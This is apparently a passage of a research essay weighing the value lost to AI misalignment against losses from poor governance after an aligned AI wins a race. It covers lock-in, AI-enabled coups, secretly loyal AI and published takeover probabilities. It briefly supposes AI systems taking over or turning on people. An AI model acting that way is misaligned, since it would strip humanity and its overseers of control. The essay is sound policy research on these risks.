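A value of 0.6 for a hasty choice is far too high if most lasting mistakes ruin the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad. One reason is that a good enough civilisation might keep improving until it comes close to the best possible. On this view, people would overcome mild lock-ins, so the only ones that matter much are catastrophes.

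MacAskill and Assadi reject this view. An immortal dictator might work out what is right and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Different groups might also divide up space. If ten groups settled equal shares of the stars, and three used theirs well while the other seven created nothing of value, the future would be worth about 30 percent of what was possible.

One critic of their paper defended a weaker version of Bostrom's view, in which middling outcomes can happen but *most* lock-ins that matter leave less than a tenth of the value people could otherwise have reached. In the model, *u* would then be below 0.09, and at *k* = 0.3 the loss would be at least 27 percent instead of 10. If half the permanent early choices were that bad and the rest were worth 0.6, the loss would be about 19 percent.

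Part of this dispute is about which future to compare outcomes with. Forethought's illustrative figure for Flourishing, 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, allows few middling outcomes. If the average is 10 percent and no future has negative value, at most one in five futures can reach 50 percent. But the unhurried international project would probably fall well short of the best feasible future too. In the invented example where that project is worth 400 units out of a possible 1,000, a future worth 80 units has 8 percent of the best feasible value but 20 percent of the project's value.

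The severity of a mistake probably also depends on which choice it affects. Mistakes about who owns space seem likely to be moderately severe, provided that several groups get a share and some use it well. If thousands of groups get a share, their successes and failures would largely average out, and the original division would matter even less. Mistakes in the goals of a single AI that governs everyone could lose almost all the value, because nobody else would have the resources to do better. A wrong decision about digital minds could even make the value negative if it caused vast numbers of them to suffer.

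The severe view also weakens the case for deciding early. If the winner's rushed choice would be nearly as worthless as its rival's, and just as hard to revise, choosing first achieves almost nothing. A winner can justify haste by pointing to the danger from a rival only if it believes its own hasty choices would be fairly good.

### Fixing a process instead of an outcome

A winner could try to avoid the problem by permanently settling how decisions are made while leaving the decisions open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI systems would protect elections without dictating the results. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs to decide what to do with the future.

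One objection is that committing to a fixed process is itself a lock-in, because somebody has to decide who takes part, how many votes it takes to change something, and which AI advisers people may consult. If only biological humans can vote, digital minds can't vote to change that rule. A majority might also vote to end the reflection early, and a process that forbids this would overrule the people it is supposed to serve.

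Suppose in the model that a hastily designed process leads to a future worth 0.8, much better than the 0.6 from a hastily chosen outcome, but that AI protects the process so well that *k* is 0.9. The loss is then 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 10 percent, the same as in the starting case. A process is worth making permanent only if it is very good or if people can use it to change the process itself.

Leaving everything open doesn't avoid the objection, because the strongest group would then decide how people make decisions. Rivals may also find it harder to agree on a permanent procedure than on preventing disasters that would kill them all, which favours modest agreements that give people more time to decide.

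MacAskill and Assadi propose a temporary ban on claiming or settling space. They also propose a reauthorisation clause in major treaties, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital minds, so that a treaty lapses unless its members renew it. The UN Charter had no such clause for the veto, which stayed in force while a committee failed to choose a date for a review of the Charter. If the veto had been due to lapse in 1955, the countries that held it would have had a strong reason to negotiate.

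Expiry dates are dangerous for some rules. If renewing a ban on biological weapons required every member's agreement, one reckless government could end it by refusing. Such a ban should continue by default, with a way to amend it that no single member can block. The winner's own temporary powers, however, should lapse unless people the winner doesn't control decide to renew them. Otherwise, ten years of emergency authority could lead to permanent rule.

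## Comparing these losses with the loss from misalignment

Someone with limited time and money may have to choose between making AI easier to control and making its controllers govern better. The choice depends partly on whether misalignment or poor governance would lose more value. Comparing them requires a single figure for the loss from everything that can go wrong after someone wins the race with aligned AI.

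### Combining the four sources

Suppose, for illustration, that securitization, secrecy, military or executive control, and hasty lock-in would each destroy 10 percent of the value of victory. The total depends on how much they overlap:

- If all four are different names for the same damage, the total is 10 percent.
- If each removes a tenth of whatever the others leave, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66 remains, and the total is 34 percent.
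- If nothing overlaps and the losses simply add up, the total is 40 percent.

Adding the four losses together is hard to justify because one decision can cause all of them. The process often starts with fear of theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that keeping model weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. A government that helps will probably introduce security clearances and classified buildings, so that only a few people can use the strongest models. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, this exclusive access makes it easier to build AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one person. The same few people would then make the lasting choices.

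Anyone estimating the loss from secrecy will therefore tend to imagine a project that is also military and under emergency rule. They will probably imagine the same project when estimating the loss from military control, so adding the two estimates would count its failings twice.

Even separate losses add up to less when they occur in the same projects. Suppose half of all winning projects suffer from all four problems, each of which removes 20 percent of the remaining value, and the other half suffer from none. Each problem still removes 10 percent on average, but the combined loss is 30 percent, compared with 34 percent if the problems occurred independently.

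The problems can also make one another worse. An obedient army is less dangerous if legislators can inspect it, and a secret plan does less harm if the president is weak. Suppose 5 percent of the value of winning is lost to secrecy alone, 5 percent to military control alone, and 20 percent to both together. Secrecy then adds a loss of 5 percent if the project is civilian and 15 percent if it is military. Adding up the losses from each problem on its own will therefore underestimate the total.

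One way to avoid double counting is to estimate each loss only for futures that have avoided the previous ones. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note, does this for futures without an AI takeover. Two people, named only as Mia and Will, estimated the chance that such a future would pass each of four tests if AI fully automates its own research in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

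| Chance of success, given success in the rows above | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and combine their views well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
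| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Extreme concentration means fewer than 20 people hold power. The bottom row is the product of the rows above it, on a scale where a near-best future is worth 1. Mia calls some of her numbers "illegible guesses", and Will is especially unsure about the last test.

Relative to the 2035 world, getting AI in 2027 loses 22 percent of the value by Mia's estimates and 35 percent by Will's. These are probably the closest published figures to the loss caused by a race, though AI could arrive early without a race, and the 2035 world might have raced too. Mia attributes the loss mainly to coups. She puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if it gains a decisive advantage, at 22 percent in 2027, 10 percent in 2035 and 7 percent in 2045.

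The comparison may also understate the loss from haste, because an early date makes an American victory more likely, and both estimators count that as an improvement. If the first row covered only American victories and the other rows stayed the same, Mia's estimated loss would rise from 22 to about 30 percent.

### When the institutional loss is larger

The value of winning is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *p* is the misalignment loss and *d* is the institutional loss. Eliminating the institutional loss would raise this value to 1 − *p*, a gain of (1 − *p*)*d*. Eliminating the misalignment loss would raise it to 1 − *d*, a gain of *p*(1 − *d*). Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves *d* − *p*, so

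**fixing institutions gains more than fixing alignment exactly when *d* is greater than *p***

With *p* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.40, the value of winning is 0.45. Perfect institutions would add 0.30, and perfect alignment would add 0.15. The rule also holds for small improvements. Cutting *d* by one percentage point adds 0.75 points here, while cutting *p* by one point adds 0.60.

If a world run by misaligned AI has some value, *m*, then institutions matter more when *d* exceeds *p*(1 − *m*). If *p* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.3, the threshold for *d* falls from 0.25 to 0.175.

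Published figures for *p* range from about 5 to 75 percent, partly because they describe different events. The highest figures assume that developers go as fast as they can. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. If developers go at full speed and this period lasts a year and a half, the post puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent. It suggests about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. The post gives both numbers "for the sake of example", but they are close to what some researchers believe.

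In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover with almost no dedicated safety effort, and 7 percent under the most ambitious plan. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, said that AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. He still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under his team's own Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

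Lower figures usually cover a wider range of futures, including some in which AI develops slowly or society takes more care. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. The surveys asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, which a human dictator might also cause. In a forum comment, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, puts the chance of disastrous outcomes from AI at 10 percent or more, but he doesn't separate misalignment from other causes.

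If the risk from misalignment is 5 to 10 percent, as the surveys estimate, institutions are the larger problem whether *d* is 22 or 35 percent. If the risk is 25 percent, as Samotsvety estimates, which problem is larger depends on whether Mia or Will is right. If it is 75 percent, misalignment is by far the larger problem.

The AI Futures Project's other estimates support the same conclusion. Its *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) gives the team's guesses at the probability that a company's chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. They range from 2 to 20 percent, and would be higher if they included takeovers by small cabals. Even if such a dictatorship destroyed everything of value, this route would add at most 0.20 to *d*. Kokotajlo likewise ranked loss of control first and concentration of power second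 on a Lawfare podcast, ahead of world war, unemployment and bioterrorism. But he also argued that a company whose superintelligence obeyed it perfectly would still have carried out a power grab.

Both losses should be estimated for the same future. Pairing the 75 percent risk of takeover in a full-speed takeoff with a *d* from a decade-long one would understate the importance of institutions. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how much slowing improves both the chance of avoiding a takeover and the value of a future without one. Moving from the worst to the best of Greenblatt's plans raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25 to 93 percent, which multiplies the expected value by 3.7. Moving from 2027 to 2035 multiplies the value of a future without a takeover by 1.29 in Mia's estimates and 1.54 in Will's. If *p* were 10 percent, eliminating it would multiply the expected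 value by 1.11, and slowing down would then help mainly by improving how AI is governed.

### The order of removal

The share of the total loss that each problem causes depends on which is solved first. With *p* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.40, a victory won by racing is worth 45 points out of 100, so 55 are lost. Solving misalignment recovers 15 points if institutions are still bad and 25 if they have already been fixed. The institutional loss accounts for the remaining 40 or 30 points.

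| Order of repair | Due to misalignment | Due to institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment first | 15 points | 40 points |
| Institutions first | 25 points | 30 points |
| Average of the two | 20 points | 35 points |

The shares move by 10 points because *p* × *d* = 0.10. This part of the loss is recovered only if both problems are solved, because a reformed constitution does nothing for people living under a misaligned AI, and an obedient AI is worth less when a bad government controls it.

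The order of repair can even change which problem looks larger. If *d* is 0.30 instead, repairing institutions first recovers 22.5 points and repairing alignment afterwards recovers 25, so misalignment looks larger even though *d* is greater than *p*. Averaging the two orders gives 26.25 points for institutions and 21.25 for misalignment, which agrees with the rule.

The same problem arises in Gan's model of three competing AI labs, which covers only the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 75 percent when the labs race, and about 6 percent when a common rule sets the same research effort for all of them, at the level that is best for them jointly. Gan attributes the gap partly to competition for a commercial prize, and partly to each lab counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest.

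If the contest ends, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, the risk falls to 12 percent. The contest then appears to cause 63 points of the 69-point gap, or 91 percent. But if each lab first has to account for all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards removes only 27 more points, or 39 percent of the gap.

| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
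|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The effects of Gan's two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as though every benefit of speed were three times as large. In the 75 percent case, the contest alone would make a lab demand 11 times as much added safety from another month of delay as the common rule does. With both forces, it would demand 33 times as much.

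When the average is 25 percent, the method also attributes most of the risk to the danger that labs ignore instead of to the contest. Gan calls the numbers an illustrative scenario. The method stops working below a risk of about 12 percent, where the contest's share falls to zero, so it cannot divide up the 5 to 10 percent risks in the surveys.

Removing either of Gan's forces closes most of the gap, so removing the other afterwards achieves less. Misalignment and institutional failure interact in the opposite way. Progress on alignment makes better institutions more valuable, because it makes people more likely to be in charge of the result. Someone who expects alignment to be solved soon should therefore worry more about who will control the AI.

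### MacAskill's model

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, makes a much stronger claim about how much the quality of the future matters. He illustrates his formula, Surviving times Flourishing, with an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one, which gives an expected value of 8 percent of the best.

Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 percent of the best feasible level, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. MacAskill therefore says the shortfall in Flourishing is 36 times as large as the shortfall in Surviving. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would be worth as much as removing all risk to survival.

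The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. MacAskill and his co-author Philip Trammell consider a range of reasonable estimates. The Flourishing shortfall is 1.9 times the Surviving shortfall at 65 percent for Surviving and 50 percent for Flourishing, and 9,801 times at 99 and 1 percent. They lean towards a ratio of about 100.

These categories do not quite match *p* and *d*. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a failure to survive if its value stays within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By that definition, a coup that destroys nearly all value is a failure to survive, while an AI takeover that leaves a moderately good world is a failure to flourish. Treating the 20 percent as misalignment anyway would give *p* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.90.

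Racing causes very little of that 90 percent, since most patient, well-meaning societies would also fall far short of the best feasible future. Mia's estimates imply a shortfall of 79 points out of 100 in 2027 and 73 in 2035, so the earlier date accounts for 6 of the 79 points. Will's imply shortfalls of 95.6 and 93.2, so the earlier date accounts for 2.4 points. The rest comes from problems that would exist without any hurry, such as rulers who never look for better values.

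Changing the reference future can reverse MacAskill's comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that an unhurried international project would reach 12 percent of the best feasible value and winning a race would reach 10 percent. Measured against the project, *d* is 1 − 10 ÷ 12, or about 17 percent. This is less than the 20 percent risk to survival, so misalignment becomes the larger problem. The ratio falls from 36 to 0.8, although winning the race would still reach 10 percent of the best feasible value.

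MacAskill and Trammell also warn that survival and flourishing are correlated. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a Flourishing of 1 percent. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world they saved is the badly run one. The expected Flourishing of the saved world is therefore only 1.9 percent, so saving it is worth about a fifth of what the average Flourishing of 10 percent across the two worlds suggests.

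The same reasoning applies to races. 80,000 Hours notes that some dynamics enable both AI takeovers and human power grabs. A government that ignores warnings about misalignment may also ignore its courts. If so, preventing a takeover in a reckless country saves a future with an unusually high *d*. The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can produce far more capable AI than people expect, the risk of a takeover rises, but so does the good a surviving civilisation could do. MacAskill and Trammell find this second argument less persuasive.

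A problem 36 times as large may still not be the better one to work on. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing receives 10 to 100 times less attention than Surviving, but they think progress on it is probably harder. People will pay to reduce a threat to their own lives, but far fewer will pay to make a distant future better than it is already likely to be. Many of the necessary changes, such as rules for space or rights for AI systems, also require governments to agree, whereas a single foundation can fund alignment research.

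### Narrow targets and easy wins

MacAskill's low figure for Flourishing rests on the idea that a great future is easy to miss, which he and Fin Moorhouse set out in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in *Better Futures*. The value of a future may be the product of many factors, so one serious moral mistake could ruin a world that had done everything else well. For example, a society might be rich, free and peaceful but mistreat its digital minds. If there were ten such factors and a society scored 80 percent on each, it would achieve only about 11 percent of the possible value.

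Shulman objects that if the future is that fragile, improving it won't help much either. Correcting one of the ten factors would raise the value from 11 to 13 percent, and nine mistakes would remain. With more factors, somebody might multiply the value by ten and still be far from the best outcome. He thinks much more value lies in worlds where things readily go well, because wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining keep pushing people towards good decisions. On this view, the most important task is to stop something from wrecking such a world, such as a permanent dictatorship under a cruel or erratic ruler, whether AI or human.

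An average Flourishing of 10 percent is compatible with either picture. Every surviving future might be worth about 10 percent. Alternatively, one in nine might be a world where things go well unless a dictator takes over, while the other eight reach only 0.1 percent of the possible value. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 20 percent in all of them, and the good world has a further 10 percent chance of a ruinous dictatorship. These invented numbers give the following gains, in points out of 100:

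| Improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the risk of an AI takeover | 2.0 |
| Eliminate the risk of dictatorship in the good world | 0.9 |
| Make the fragile worlds ten times as good | 0.6 |

MacAskill's 72-point shortfall remains, but most of it lies in fragile worlds that nobody knows how to fix. Most of the realistic gains come from preventing takeovers and dictatorships. In the good world, *d* is 10 percent and *p* is 20 percent, so misalignment is the larger of the two problems.

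Defenders of the narrow-target view can answer that such easy worlds may be very rare. People have made terrible moral mistakes while feeling sure they were right, and AI could help them pursue those mistakes more efficiently. Mia and Will disagree mostly about how rare easy worlds are. In a 2027 world without extreme concentration of power or another catastrophe, Mia sees a 57 percent chance that people with good enough values hold power, while Will sees a 16 percent chance. Will thinks it possible that only people already fairly close to utilitarianism, the view that morality aims at the greatest total welfare, would qualify.

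Shulman's argument can hold even if easy worlds are rare, since one near-perfect future is worth as much as a thousand futures that each achieve 0.1 percent of its value. But it holds only if the chance of reaching those easy worlds depends on events people can influence. If he is right, the most important losses after an aligned victory would come from lasting seizures of power. Clumsy regulation or a few years of unnecessary secrecy would matter mainly if they made such a seizure more likely.

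### Trading one loss for the other

Some measures reduce *p* at the cost of a higher *d*. Suppose *p* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.10, so the value of winning is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. If putting AI under emergency government control cuts *p* to 0.20, the value stays at 0.675 as long as 1 − *d* is 0.675 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.84. The country can therefore accept a rise in *d* from 0.10 to at most about 0.16. In general,

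**highest acceptable *d* = 1 − (old value of winning) ÷ (1 − new *p*)**

The same five-point cut in misalignment risk is worth more when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 75 to 70 percent would justify a rise in *d* from 0.10 to 0.25, because the chance of an aligned victory grows by a fifth, from 25 to 30 percent.

The AI Futures Project describes one such tradeoff in its proposal. Under the regime that would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the government acts on assessors' judgements of how dangerous each company is. The project warns that this leaves more room for government malice than setting the same computing limits for everyone, because officials could use the assessments to punish a company they dislike.

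Compared with doing nothing, the regime would be worthwhile even if it raised *d* from 0.10 to 0.62. But a government could instead choose the simpler rule of equal computing limits. Suppose, for illustration, that this rule would cut *p* to 0.50 without affecting *d*. The riskier regime would then be better only if its *d* stayed below 0.25. A government that compares emergency powers only with inaction will therefore accept far too much damage.

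The trade-off also disappears if a measure reduces both losses. Kokotajlo's Plan A would have companies publish how they train their models, partly so that outsiders can check the safety work and everyone can see what values the AI has. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding immediately slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. If so, secrecy about research raises both *p* and *d*. However, Gan's result does not cover foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to catch up.

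Slowing down without publishing everything could also reduce both losses, since it gives people more time to study the AI and to notice a power grab. Shulman warns that this may fail if the United States slows down alone, because China would close the gap and both countries would have less time for safety when the most dangerous systems arrived. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If Shulman is right, a country may have to accept a higher *d* to keep enough of a lead for safety, though it can probably avoid much of that increase if the AI Futures Project is right.

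People who agree about *p* can still disagree about these trades, because they make different assumptions about what follows an aligned victory. The numbers in the table are illustrative except Mia's, which are her own judgements.

| Parameter | What people disagree about | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference future | Whether to compare a raced victory with the best feasible future or an unhurried international project | If they are worth 10, 100 and 12 points, *d* is 90 percent against the best future and 17 percent against the project |
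| Probability of a power grab | Whether haste makes one much more likely | Mia's American coup risk is 22 percent in 2027 and 10 percent in 2035. If a coup destroys half the value, it adds 11 or 5 points to *d* |
| Severity of a power grab | Whether a secure dictator would be fairly harmless or, as Davidson fears, worse than an AI takeover | At a 20 percent risk, destroying a tenth of the value adds 2 points to *d*, and destroying all of it adds 20 |
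| Permanence | Whether people can later undo a hasty choice | If the choice is worth 0.6 and a considered one 0.9, a 10 percent chance of permanence loses 3 percent, and a 90 percent chance loses 30 |
| Moral view | Whether good futures are a narrow target, and whether a world run by misaligned AI has any value | A narrow target raises *d* when the best feasible future is the reference. If an AI-run world is worth 0.3 and *p* is 0.25, institutions matter more once *d* passes 17.5 percent instead of 25 |
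| Overlap | Whether the four sources cause the same damage or separate damage | Four losses of 10 percent total between 10 and 40 percent |
| Who would otherwise win | Whether a rival's victory would be worse | *d* stays the same, but a worse rival makes racing easier to justify. Mia puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50 percent if China dominates, against 22 percent for an American coup in 2027 |
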